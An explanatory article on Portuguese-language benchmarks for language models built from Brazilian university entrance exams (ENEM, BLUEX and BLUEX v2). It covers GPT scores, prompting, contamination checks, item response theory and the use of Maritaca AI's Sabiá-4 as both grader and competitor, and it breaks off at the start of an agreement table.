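# Maritaca AI's Portuguese benchmarks: BLUEX and the ENEM tests of GPT models

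## Brazilian entrance exams as tests for language models

Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company, and researchers at the University of Campinas (UNICAMP) have turned Brazil's university entrance exams into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, for comparing language models. A language model is a program, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that learns from a very large body of text to produce more text. The group's main works are two 2023 papers that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ENEM (Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio, the national exam for university admission), and BLUEX, a 2023 dataset of multiple-choice questions from the entrance exams of UNICAMP and the University of São Paulo (USP). In 2026 the group added a version of BLUEX with questions that need written answers. Brazilian examiners wrote the exams for Brazilian teenagers, almost entirely in Portuguese. Most research on language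 models uses tests in English, and many of the Portuguese tests that existed in 2023 were translations.

### The group behind the benchmarks

Rodrigo Nogueira founded and runs Maritaca AI and is a volunteer professor at UNICAMP, according to *Rodrigo Frassetto Nogueira*, a profile on the site of FAPESP, São Paulo's research funding agency. His co-authors on the exam work include Ramon Pires, Thales Sales Almeida, Hugo Abonizio, Thiago Laitz and Giovana Kerche Bonás.

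The company also sells language models, the Sabiá family, which it makes by training existing models further on Portuguese text. Customers can run them on servers in São Paulo (Maritaca AI, *Inference 100% in Brazil*). Largely the same people write the tests and train the models. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), which presents the newest generation, lists as authors all six researchers named above and everyone who wrote the 2023 BLUEX paper. On *Maritaca's Blog*, the company describes a "benchmark-centric development cycle" for Sabiá, so it uses test scores to help decide what to build.

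How much this commercial interest matters depends on the paper. *Evaluating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Models on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (Nunes, Primi and colleagues, 2023) tested only OpenAI's models, so Maritaca AI had no product in the comparison. *BLUEX* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2023) ranked two Sabiá models from Maritaca AI alongside GPT-4. A company can favour its own product without dishonesty by choosing a test that suits the product's strengths, and extra training on Portuguese text is an advantage that would show on a Brazilian exam. However, examiners wrote the questions and answer keys to select students, not to rank models, and both research teams published their data and code, so others can repeat the runs. The teams still chose which questions to leave out, how to word the prompt and which rival models to include.

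### The three exams

ENEM is the largest of the exams. About 3.4 million students sat both days of the 2025 edition, according to O Popular's *MEC libera notas do Enem 2025 nesta sexta*. The official notice from Inep (2026), the federal institute that runs the exam, sets four tests of 45 multiple-choice questions with five options each, on languages, human sciences, natural sciences and mathematics, plus an essay in Portuguese. Five questions in the languages test are in English or Spanish, whichever the candidate chose at registration. Two markers independently give each essay up to 200 points for each of five skills, for a maximum of 1,000. A third marker reads it if, for instance, their totals differ by more than 100 points.

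A university may admit students on their ENEM results alone, accept those results as an alternative to its own exam, or use them as one part of a larger selection. Guardieiro, Raimundo and Poco, in *Analyzing the Equity of the Brazilian National High School Exam*, describe the two best-known uses, which are entry to the federal universities through a central system, Sisu, and scholarships through a programme, ProUni. Official multiple-choice marks come from item response theory, a statistical method that takes the difficulty of each question into account, so they are not simply a count of right answers.

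UNICAMP and USP, both in the state of São Paulo, run their own entrance exams. Comvest organises UNICAMP's exam and Fuvest organises USP's. UNICAMP offers 2,523 of its 3,358 regular places for 2027 through its own exam (UNICAMP, 2026) and has a separate route for candidates who apply with ENEM results. Both universities' exams have a multiple-choice first phase and a second phase that requires written answers.

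| Exam | Organiser | Multiple-choice questions | Options per question | Score from guessing | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEM | Inep | 180 | 5 | 20% | One essay |
| UNICAMP | Comvest | 72 | 4 | 25% | Essay and 28 questions over two days |
| USP | Fuvest | 80 | 5 | 20% | Essay and 22 questions over two days |

The exam programme from UNICAMP (2025) divides the 72 first-phase questions into 12 on mathematics, 12 on Portuguese language and literature, 7 on English, 21 on the natural sciences and 20 on the human sciences. In the second phase, some questions depend on the degree applicants choose. Applicants to medicine answer seven questions on biology and five on chemistry, while applicants to history answer questions on history and geography.

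USP uses its first phase to select candidates for the second. Fuvest (2026) invites four candidates per place, provided they answered at least 24 of the 80 questions correctly. Blind guessing would yield 16 on average. In the second phase, at least two examiners independently mark each answer from zero to five against a grid of expected answers. Before marking starts, they adjust the grid using a sample of real papers so that unforeseen valid answers also earn points. This marking takes far more labour than checking a letter against a key, which partly explains why the first benchmarks kept to multiple choice.

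### Scores, prompts and contamination

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so 59 right answers out of 118 is an accuracy of 50%. The figure means little without the chance level, which is the average accuracy of random guessing. On the UNICAMP questions, where the chance level is 25%, an accuracy of 40% is a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, (40 − 25) / (100 − 25). On the USP questions, where the chance level is 20%, the same accuracy is a quarter of the way.

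The score also depends on the prompt, the text given to the model. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples. One from Nunes and colleagues consists of a single 2009 ENEM question about fossil fuels and the carbon cycle. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question. The same team used three, on the style of a newspaper-like column, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the tiling of a swimming pool. A chain-of-thought prompt makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. In the swimming-pool example, the solution gives the tiled area of every design (for a pool 9 metres long, 5 wide and 2 deep, 9 × 5 + 2 × 2 × (9 + 5) = 101 square metres) before identifying the smallest.

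Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If the training data include a web page with the answers to ENEM 2015, for example, the model may reproduce the right letter without solving the question, and its accuracy on that edition will overstate its ability. Any public exam carries this risk, because past papers and their answer keys circulate freely and students practise on them.

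Yearly exams reduce the risk that a model has memorised the test questions. Examiners write new questions every year, and a model cannot have memorised them if its training data end before the exam takes place. The official answers are published soon afterwards, so researchers always have a recent edition that they can mark reliably. For ENEM 2026, Inep promised the answers within ten working days of the second test day. Nunes and colleagues relied on this timing when they used ENEM 2022, which candidates sat in November of that year. OpenAI's documentation gave September 2021 as the end of the training data for the models in the study.

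The argument depends on the developer's stated cutoff date for the training data, which outsiders can seldom check. The texts quoted in a question may also be much older than the question. ENEM 2022 included a passage from Arendt's *The Human Condition*, a book that a large training set may well contain, so a model may know the passage even if the question and its answer key are new to it. Once the key is public, the next generation of models can train on it, and researchers need the following year's exam. In 2026 the first phase at UNICAMP fell on 18 October, USP's on 1 November and ENEM on 8 and 15 November, so those exams are still new to any model whose training data stop before mid-October.

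### From the Turing test to ENEM

The idea of giving ENEM to machines is older than GPT. In 2017 two computer scientists at USP, Silveira and Mauá, proposed the exam in *University Entrance Exam as a Guiding Test for Artificial Intelligence* as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. They argued that the Turing test gives engineers little to work towards, because conversation has no boundaries and the judges only decide pass or fail. An entrance exam is a real task that people also take, with a clear score and a very large but limited subject matter. They also cited the computer scientist Ernest Davis's point that the community trying to solve a test should not be the one that designs it.

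Silveira and Mauá cite earlier attempts at school exams, such as a Japanese project on university entrance papers and a system called Aristo that reached 71.3% on science questions for American fourth-graders. They caution that a program with a human-level ENEM score might still be "very far" from human intelligence, but say it would have to do useful things well, such as understanding text and drawing inferences.

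Inep published past exams only as PDFs that mix text and pictures, so the two researchers converted them by hand into a machine-readable format. They split each question into a header (the passage to read), a statement (the question itself) and five alternatives, and labelled it by what it required, such as understanding the passage or knowing outside facts. The first version covered 510 questions on the human sciences and languages from 2010 to 2015. It grew into a public dataset, the ENEM Challenge, with exams from 2009 to 2017 and extra labels for mathematics and chemistry; Nunes and colleagues count 1,754 questions in it. According to the project page, USP's *The ENEM Challenge* (2018), the informal aim is to get "a digital student" into a leading Brazilian university.

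One 2017 method treated each exam question as a search. It joined the question to each alternative in turn, looked for the document that shared the most words with the combined text, and chose the alternative with the best match. Another used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words so that words of similar meaning lie close together. It added up the vectors of the words in the question and, separately, in each alternative, then picked the alternative whose total pointed in the direction closest to the question's. Neither method took into account the question's argument or even the order of its words.

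On the 390 questions without pictures, six such methods averaged between 24.2% and 27.0%, compared with 20% for guessing. These averages overstate the methods' skill, because Silveira and Mauá ran two versions of the search on each exam paper and reported the better result, which raises the average even if neither version has any skill. With 390 questions, luck alone typically moves a guesser's score about two percentage points up or down, so the lowest of the six averages is hard to distinguish from chance. The word vectors on their own scored 40% on the 2010 human sciences paper and 17.1% on those of 2013 and 2015.

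A year later Silveira and Mauá (2018), in *Advances in Automatically Solving the ENEM*, raised the range to between 26% and 29.3%. They added related words to the searches, using word vectors and WordNet, a database of synonyms and other links between words, and combined several weak solvers into one. The master's thesis behind this work, Silveira (2018), *Solving University entrance assessment using information retrieval*, reports 28% for word vectors used directly and 29.3% for a majority vote among the solvers. Silveira called the results "slightly above random guessing" and suggested that human-level scores might require real text understanding and common sense. All these figures are for text questions without mathematics, so the whole exam would have been harder.

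### Portuguese tests in 2023

By 2023 language models could do much more, but there were few tests for them in Portuguese. Almeida and colleagues surveyed the existing ones. PLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, was made by running English datasets through Google Translate and another translation program. MKQA had better translations, done by people, but its 10,000 questions came from an English collection and were the same in all 26 of its languages. Human translators also produced the Portuguese parts of MASSIVE, a set of commands for voice assistants, and of the Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Translated tests can show whether a model can handle Portuguese sentences, but they won't necessarily cover Brazilian history or literature.

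The native tasks, written in Portuguese from the start, were mostly narrow. FaQuAD contains questions about Brazilian higher education whose answers appear word for word in an accompanying document. ASSIN and its successor, ASSIN 2, contain pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one follows from the other and how close they are in meaning. Another dataset contains 15,000 tweets about television programmes, which annotators labelled positive, neutral or negative. Delfino, Cuconato and colleagues (2018), in *Using Open Wordnet-PT for Question Answering on Legal Domain*, had built a harder native dataset from the Brazilian bar exam, which only about 20% of candidates pass. The ENEM Challenge covered general school knowledge.

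Almeida and colleagues write that Portuguese is the fifth most spoken language in the world, but that researchers had run few standardized tests of language models in it, partly because good datasets were lacking. Nunes and colleagues also found few studies of language models on Portuguese tasks, and described their own as the first to evaluate GPT-4 on a Portuguese benchmark. The ENEM Challenge alone was not enough. Its newest questions dated from 2017, four years before the GPT models' training data ended, so high scores might partly reflect memorization. It also included only the text of its questions, which often came with a picture, graph or map.

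## Multiple-choice experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ENEM

In March 2023, Nunes and colleagues tested the newly released GPT-4 and several older GPT-3.5 models on ENEM 2022. All of these models are now generations out of date, but later studies of ENEM reused the prompts, code and question files.

### GPT-4 on ENEM 2022

OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4's image input, so the team dropped every question that needed a picture. They also dropped the five foreign-language questions. That left 118 of the 180 questions: 33 on languages, 37 on the human sciences, 26 on the natural sciences and 22 on mathematics. The exclusions removed more than half of the mathematics questions, which inflated the overall scores because mathematics was the models' worst subject.

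The team tested each model with zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts. For the chain-of-thought prompt, the team added explanations to the solved examples, drawing on school teachers' discussions of the exam. They also instructed the model to identify the plausible alternatives, choose one, justify it and explain why the others were wrong. When one of the three example questions was being tested, the team removed it from the prompt.

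The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Area (questions) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought | GPT-4, zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages (33) | 25 | 27 | 23 | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| Human sciences (37) | 34 | 33 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Natural sciences (26) | 19 | 22 | 17 | 22 | 20 | 23 |
| Mathematics (22) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
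| Total (118) | 82 | 90 | 87 | 94 | 95 | 103 |

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 79.66% zero-shot to 87.29% with chain of thought. The solved examples alone added one correct answer. Written reasoning added eight more, five of them in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 50.00% to 72.73%. If the four areas counted equally, as they do in the real exam, the overall scores would be 76.2% and 85.9%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also did better in mathematics with chain of thought, but it got nine fewer answers right across languages and the natural sciences, and its total fell from 90 to 87. Another GPT-3.5 model, code-davinci-002, fell from 86 to 83 even though its mathematics score rose from 6 to 11. This may be because weaker models make more mistakes in their written reasoning, which can lead them to miss questions about the meaning of a text that they would have got right by answering directly.

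A score on 118 questions is a fairly rough measure. If the questions are treated as a random sample of ENEM-style questions, GPT-4's best score of 87.3% has a standard error of √(0.873 × 0.127 / 118), or about 3.1 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way, so a true accuracy of 82% or 92% would fit the result.

Comparisons between prompts are somewhat firmer, because the questions are the same under each. Their strength depends on how many answers changed in each direction, but the totals give only the net change. If GPT-4 gained nine answers between zero-shot and chain of thought and lost none, chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 250 tries, compared with about once in 13 if it gained 15 and lost 6. The gain of five mathematics answers is too small to be conclusive alone, but all three models gained four or five from chain of thought, which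 is harder to attribute to chance.

### Signs of memorisation

The models could have seen the older exams in the ENEM Challenge during training, so Nunes and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing the models' results on those exams with their results on ENEM 2022. They used zero-shot prompts and removed questions that involved images, mathematical reasoning or chemical symbols, which left 916 questions from 2009 to 2017 and 88 from 2022.

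GPT-4 averaged 94.56% on the old exams and scored 90.91% on the 2022 exam. The team took this drop as a sign that GPT-4 had to some extent memorised the old answers. The 2022 questions don't seem to have been harder, since all four GPT-3.5 models scored higher on them than their average on the old exams (GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 86.36% against 81.32%). This makes memorisation a more reasonable suspicion than GPT-4's drop alone would.

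The gap is only about three answers out of 88, though, and a model with a true accuracy of 94.56% would do this badly roughly one time in ten. GPT-4's scores on the individual old exams ranged from 89.25%, on the second of two held in 2016, to 98.91% in 2012. The 2022 score is within that range, and so above the score on the second 2016 exam, whose answers had been public for years before the training data ended.

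In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported from its own checks that contamination had little effect on most exam scores, though that summary did not include ENEM. It flagged 39% of the questions in an LSAT, the American law school admission test, for contamination, and the text-only version of GPT-4 scored higher on the rest of the test (167) than on the whole (161). The models may still have memorised a few ENEM answers, but the yearly scores are too noisy to show this.

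### Adding the images

*Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (Pires, Almeida and colleagues, 2023) restored the questions that the first study had left out. By November 2023, OpenAI offered a version of GPT-4 that accepted images, and the ENEM 2023 exam was available. The team built a dataset for each of the two years with all 179 valid questions, including the English ones (Inep had annulled one mathematics question each year). Each year, 44 questions needed an image. The files are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, and the team later added the 2024 exam.

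Models that accept only text needed captions in place of images, and ENEM already supplies them. Inep prints an orange booklet for candidates with visual impairments, which replaces the pictures with descriptions to be read aloud. The team extracted these descriptions, corrected them by hand and turned spoken mathematics back into symbols, so that "v is equal to zero" became an equation. They gave the models tables as formatted text.

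Each question then ran without its images and with captions, and the vision model also received the images themselves. All runs used the chain-of-thought prompt from the first study. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Condition | ENEM 2022 | ENEM 2023 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No images | 67.60 | 71.51 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Captions | 68.72 | 73.74 | 5.0 |
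| GPT-4 | No images | 78.21 | 83.80 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4 | Captions | 84.92 | 90.50 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No images | 72.07 | 81.01 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Captions | 79.89 | 86.03 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4 with vision | No images | 72.63 | 80.45 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 with vision | Images | 79.33 | 86.03 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 with vision | Captions | 81.01 | 89.94 | 8.9 |

The vision model answered more questions correctly when it was given captions describing the images than when it was given the images themselves. The difference was seven questions on ENEM 2023, four of them in mathematics, and three on ENEM 2022, none in mathematics. The text-only GPT-4 with captions had the best score on ENEM 2023, 90.50%, which was one more correct answer than the vision model got with the same captions.

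Pires and colleagues concluded that the model's handling of images had room for improvement. That is probably right, but whoever writes a caption also does part of the candidate's work. Describing a graph for someone who can't see it means deciding which features matter and putting them into words, which a sighted candidate has to do alone. The gap between the model's scores with captions and with images therefore reflects the caption writer's help as well as the model's ability to interpret images.

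The scores without images are higher than one might expect. In the human sciences section of the 2023 exam, the vision model answered 43 of 45 questions correctly without seeing any images. Six of those 45 questions supposedly required an image, so the model answered at least four of them correctly from the text alone. Some illustrated questions can evidently be answered from their wording or the alternatives, so a correct answer to one is weak evidence that a model can read illustrations.

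Mathematics remained the hardest area. With captions, GPT-4 scored 72.73% in mathematics on ENEM 2023 and 100% in the human sciences. The team limited each answer to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the first study had allowed 4,000. The lower limit could have cut off long calculations before they reached an answer, which would have lowered the mathematics scores most.

### The gap between 2022 and 2023

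The second study offered another way to look for contamination. The training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended before both ENEM 2022 and ENEM 2023. The training data of GPT-4 Turbo and the vision model ended in April 2023, so it could have included ENEM 2022 but not ENEM 2023.

In Pires and colleagues' results, GPT-4 Turbo had the largest difference between the two years among the three text-only models, both with captions and without images. However, they write that it had the smallest difference and that this counts against contamination.

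The correction helps the team's conclusion. Every model did better on the 2023 exam, which the team suggests was easier. If GPT-4 Turbo had memorised answers from 2022, its score for that year would have risen and the difference between the two years would have shrunk. GPT-4 Turbo also scored lower on ENEM 2022 than GPT-4, which had no chance to memorise it. Still, with captions the three models' differences are 9, 10 and 11 answers, so the ranking depends on single questions. The differences without images are more spread out, at 7, 10 and 16 answers, and support the same conclusion a little more convincingly.

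These results also weaken the earlier case for memorisation. GPT-4's scores on two exams that came after its training data ended differ by 5.6 points, more than the 3.7-point gap that made Nunes and colleagues suspect memorisation. The two studies used different mixes of questions, but editions of ENEM clearly vary enough in difficulty to produce a 3.7-point gap without memorisation.

### From percent correct to an ENEM grade

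These percentages are not ENEM grades, which use a separate scale for each of the four areas, according to Inep's guide for candidates, *Entenda a Sua Nota no Enem* (2012). On each scale, 500 is the average score of public-school students who finished secondary school in 2009, and 100 points is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores varied. In 2011, a candidate with 15 of 45 answers right in mathematics received 504.0, and one with 24 right in the human sciences received 507.0. A perfect paper received 953.0 in mathematics and 795.5 in languages.

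A candidate's score also depends on which questions they get right. In an example from Inep, two people each answer five of ten questions correctly. The one who got the five easiest right scores 480, and the one who got the five hardest right scores 310. Someone who can answer the hard questions should also be able to answer the easy ones, so the scoring method treats the second person's correct answers as mostly lucky guesses.

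The calculation rests on a formula for the chance P that a candidate answers a given question correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the candidate's ability, measured in standard deviations from the average. The other three quantities vary by question. The difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that a very weak candidate guesses the answer correctly.

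On a hard question with b = 1, a = 1.5 and c = 0.2, an average candidate (θ = 0) has a chance of answering correctly of 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + exp(1.5)), or about 35%. The chance rises to 60% at θ = 1 and 85% at θ = 2. On an easy question that differs only in its difficulty, b = −1, the average candidate has an 85% chance. A weak candidate with θ = −2 has a 35% chance on the easy question and 21% on the hard one.

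The chance of getting only the easy question right is 0.85 × 0.65 = 0.56 for the average candidate and 0.35 × 0.79 = 0.27 for the weak one, so this result favors the average candidate by two to one. The chances of getting only the hard question right are 0.05 and 0.14, which favors the weak candidate by almost three to one. For a real grade, Inep's software makes this calculation over all the answers at many levels of ability, then averages the levels, giving more weight to those that fit the answers and to those that are common in the population.

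This affects rankings less than the example might suggest. Inep says that the method does not significantly change the order of candidates compared with percent correct, and that its main benefits are fewer ties and comparable grades from year to year. Grades in different areas, however, are not comparable. Inep's technical note *Procedimento de cálculo das notas do Enem* (December 2011) likens comparing them to equating a person who can run 100 metres with one who can swim 100 metres.

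### Ten models on the official scale

Pires and colleagues had named item response theory as a next step. In 2025, Taschetto and Fileto of the Federal University of Santa Catarina applied it in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*. They ran ten newer models on the 2022 and 2023 datasets with the first study's code and scored the answers twice, once with Inep's official values of a, b and c and once with new values fitted to students' answers. The second method used a separate ability for each area and allowed for links between the areas.

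The main example compares two models with nearly equal accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-4o at 74.9% and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, at 75.4%. In mathematics, GPT-4o's estimated ability was −0.42 and R1's was +1.69, a gap of about two standard deviations. That difference matters to anyone choosing a model for calculations, but splitting accuracy by subject shows most of it without item response theory, since GPT-4o scored 29.55% in mathematics and R1 scored 68.18%.

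The formula matters more for the single overall score, where GPT-4o scored 1.73 and R1 scored 1.27, although R1 answered slightly more questions correctly. In the natural sciences, R1's accuracy was 13 points lower than GPT-4o's, but its ability score was almost the same (1.70 against 1.79), so the questions it got right must have counted for more.

Some of the figures look odd. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has a mathematics ability of +0.80 with an accuracy of 27.27%, while the larger Llama 4 Maverick has −0.62 with 31.82%. Scout may have correctly answered a few questions that count heavily toward the ability estimate, but Taschetto and Fileto do not explain the result. The mathematics accuracies of three OpenAI models are also fractions of 45 questions, although each exam had only 44 valid ones.

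The answers that went into the formula raise a larger doubt. R1's 75.4% is low compared with other results. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested DeepSeek's reasoning model on text-only questions from five Brazilian exams, and it scored 92.71% overall and 93.7% in mathematics. GPT-4o's score also looks low. *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024) found that GPT-4o performed about as well as Maritaca AI's Sabiá-3 across 93 exams, and Taschetto and Fileto themselves cite about 87.7% for Sabiá-3 on ENEM 2022 and 2023.

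The answer format could account for much of this. Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, compared the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Maritaca AI's MariTalk on ENEM 2022 with those of students at eight socioeconomic levels. The models' answers were mostly closer to those of richer students, but almost entirely because richer students got more questions right. For this comparison, each model could produce only one token, which left no room for working, and GPT-4 scored 23% in mathematics. Pires and colleagues had measured 68.18% for GPT-4 on the same year's mathematics test with captions and chain of thought. GPT-4o's 29.55% is much closer to the 23%, so its negative "ability" may reflect missing or truncated working more than weak mathematics.

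Even with well-collected answers, the official scale assumes that questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) proposes checking this directly by comparing a model's chance of success on each question with the curve that the formula predicts from human data. The fit may be poor, because Taschetto and Fileto cite a study of the Chinese entrance exam in which leading models made unexpected errors on easy questions. The formula treats a candidate who fails easy questions and solves hard ones as a lucky guesser, but a model with the same pattern may have solved the hard ones properly. Taschetto and Fileto leave plots of the formula's fit to future work.

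## BLUEX: from multiple-choice questions to marked written answers

BLUEX sorts exam questions by what they require, such as reading a picture, doing a calculation or knowing something about Brazil, rather than by how hard people find them, as item response theory does. Almeida and colleagues took the questions from the first-phase exams at UNICAMP and USP. A 2026 successor, BLUEX v2, uses the written second phase.

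### Building and tagging the questions

The team collected 1,095 questions from 13 exams held between 2018 and 2023, 556 of them from UNICAMP and 539 from USP. Scripts pulled the text, alternatives and images out of the exam files. Annotators then corrected the extraction errors by hand, recorded where each image belonged and noted whether the alternatives were text or pictures. They also labelled every question by subject and gave it whichever of six tags applied:

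| Tag | What the question requires | All questions (1,095) | Questions without images (638) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Facts or formulas that the question does not supply | 877 | 510 |
| Text understanding | Understanding a particular text | 882 | 551 |
| Image understanding | Understanding a picture, graph or map | 363 | 0 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Calculating or manipulating symbols | 383 | 188 |
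| Multilingual | Knowing a second language, usually English | 103 | 48 |
| Brazilian knowledge | Brazilian history, literature, geography or culture | 132 | 89 |

Most questions have more than one tag. Of the 457 questions with images, 94 lack the image-understanding tag, which means the annotators thought a candidate could answer them without studying the picture. That fits the ENEM results, where models answered several illustrated questions correctly from the text alone.

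Almeida and colleagues later enlarged the public dataset to 1,261 questions. The increase is about the size of one more year of exams.

### The 2023 results

The first experiment tested 14 models, all now long out of date. None could process images, so the team used only the 638 questions without images. Each prompt contained one solved example from the same university but a different year, and the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

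GPT-4 came first with 74.8%, followed by Maritaca AI's Sabiá 65B with 63.2%, GPT-3.5 Turbo with 58.2% and Meta's LLaMA 65B with 54.2%. Random guessing would have scored 22.0%, and several of the smaller models did no better. The average candidate scored 52.1%. For medicine, the most competitive course at both universities, the average cutoff was 86.3%.

Almeida and colleagues point out that the human scores cover the whole exam, including the questions with images. The models answered only the questions without images. This excluded 78 of the 108 chemistry questions and 68 of the 106 geography questions, but only 22 of the 123 history questions. The remaining questions required more reading and less calculation, which suited language models.

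LLaMA 65B's lead of two points over the average candidate therefore means very little, and it is also within the margin of error for 638 questions, about four points either way. GPT-4's lead of almost 23 points is more reliable. The finding that GPT-4 falls short of the medicine cutoff is more reliable still, since the missing questions would probably have lowered its score.

GPT-4 scored 85.4% on questions tagged as requiring Brazilian knowledge, but 44.7% on those tagged as requiring mathematical reasoning. No other model scored above 28% on the mathematical questions, where guessing would give 22.3%. The prompt probably lowered the mathematical scores because it didn't ask for written reasoning, which had raised GPT-4's mathematics score on ENEM. Almeida and colleagues suggest trying written reasoning on BLUEX too.

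### Automatic captions

Santos, Bonás and Almeida (2025), in *BLUEX Revisited*, brought the illustrated questions back. They added the 2024 and 2025 exams, for a total of 1,422 questions, of which 610 have images. ENEM comes with human descriptions of its pictures, but these exams did not, so the team had GPT-4o write captions in Portuguese. It wrote one set from the image alone ("blind" captions) and another with the question in view ("context" captions). These are the scores, in percent, of four of the 18 models:

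| Model | Questions without images | Questions with images, no captions | With blind captions | With context captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.1 | 66.8 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Sabiá-3 | 85.2 | 61.6 | 69.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.0 | 65.8 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 80.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 | 71.8 |

Captions added between four and nine points for these models. The context captions, which GPT-4o wrote after seeing the question, did not produce clearly higher scores than the blind ones, which suggests that GPT-4o did not often include the answer. They were also about half as long, apparently because GPT-4o left out details that the question did not need.

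With captions, the models could attempt the whole first phase, which makes the comparison with candidates fairer than in 2023. All the larger models scored above the cutoffs of about 90% of courses at the two universities. Only Llama 4 Maverick reached the highest cutoff, and only on the 2025 exam. A good first-phase score only gets a candidate into the second phase, although the team describes the models' scores as high enough for admission.

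Newer models score close to the maximum on the multiple-choice version. *Sabiá 4 Thinking*, Maritaca AI's 2026 page presenting its reasoning model, lists BLUEX scores of 96.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95.7% for GPT-5.4, 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 93% for Maritaca AI's own model. When the best models get about one question in 25 wrong, ambiguous questions and mistakes in the data can matter as much as ability.

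### How BLUEX v2 works

In June 2026, Santos, Bonás and colleagues published *BLUEX v2*, a test built from the second-phase exams of 2022 to 2025. Both universities release the answers their examiners expected, so models' answers can be marked against them.

The team downloaded the exam papers and expected answers, extracted the text with software and matched each answer to its question. Four annotators reviewed the resulting 470 questions, corrected the text, added the six tags used in the first BLUEX and removed duplicates and essay tasks. That left 395 questions, divided into 919 separately marked parts. Of these questions, 220 have images, which Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite captioned after being given both the image and the question.

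The expected answers are prose and have no marking scheme that a program can apply. Maritaca AI's Sabiá-4 turned each expected answer into a list of pass-or-fail criteria.

Santos and colleagues illustrate this with a question on the role of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, in muscle contraction. The expected answer is that ATP supplies the energy to separate the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. Sabiá-4 divided this into three criteria:

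- ATP provides energy for the process.
- The answer mentions the separation of the cross-bridges.
- The answer names actin and myosin.

The 21 models then answered the questions one part at a time. For later parts, the prompt included the earlier parts and the model's answers to them, so an early mistake could carry over, as it can for a candidate. The team excluded 39 parts whose expected answers included a drawing, leaving 880 parts and 18,480 answers.

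Sabiá-4 also marked the answers. For each criterion, it gave a true-or-false verdict and a short justification. A part's score is the share of its criteria that the answer meets, multiplied by 10. An answer that describes ATP as an energy source and names both proteins, but omits the separation of the cross-bridges, meets two of three criteria and scores 2/3 × 10 = 6.67. A model's final score is its average over all 880 parts.

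The example also shows a weakness. ATP's energy is used to separate the cross-bridges, so an answer that omits this step misses the main point but still earns two thirds of the marks. A human examiner could give the step more weight. Fuvest's examiners also adjust their marking grid to real papers, whereas Sabiá-4 drew up its criteria from one expected answer, before any model had replied. A score of 8 out of 10 on BLUEX v2 is therefore not the mark a candidate with the same answers would have received.

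### The scores of the 21 models

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 9.10 out of 10, followed by GPT-5.4 with 8.92 and GPT-5 mini with 8.90. Sabiá-4 scored 8.60 and the smaller Sabiazinho-4 scored 8.57. Meta's Llama 3.2 11B Vision was last with 4.18.

The test separates small, old models from recent ones, and Santos and colleagues present this range of almost five points as proof that it separates models well. But in their breakdown by subject, 15 of the 21 models have overall scores between 84 and 91 out of 100. Sabiá-4 is eighth with 86.3, and the next four models are within a point of it. The ranking of these 15 models depends on small differences in marking.

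Mathematics was again the hardest subject, with an average of 7.29 across all models, and philosophy was the easiest, with 8.52. Scores also varied most between models on questions tagged for mathematical reasoning. Santos and colleagues suggest that one algebra mistake can make the rest of a solution wrong, while a partly correct history argument still meets most of the marking criteria.

Questions with images averaged 7.69 and questions without them 8.23. All the models answered from captions instead of the images, which the team acknowledges as a limitation. One of the tested models, which came fifth, had written the captions. The team interprets the gap as a sign that models struggle to understand images, but it could come from details missing from the captions, the difficulty of reasoning about a diagram in words, or the illustrated questions being harder.

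### Sabiá-4 as marker and candidate

The choice of marker hardly matters in a multiple-choice test. On the original BLUEX, Maritaca AI's own Sabiazinho 4 checks the answers but only has to identify which letter a model chose, whereas the marker in BLUEX v2 has to judge whether a written answer is sufficient. Sabiá-4 wrote the v2 criteria, marked the answers and appears in the ranking. Three of the BLUEX v2 paper's five authors work for Maritaca AI and are also among the Sabiá-4 paper's authors (Laitz et al.). Maritaca AI also supplied the credits that paid for the marking.

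The authors disclose all of this and call the overlap a potential circularity. They say they chose Sabiá-4 because it is strong in Portuguese and because the credits made marking on this scale possible. They defend the choice on the grounds that the criteria come from official answers rather than Sabiá-4's own, and that its marking agreed well with human marking.

Two human reviewers marked the answers of five models to 11 question parts, using the same criteria as Sabiá-4. That gave 200 verdicts to compare:

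| Pair of markers | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
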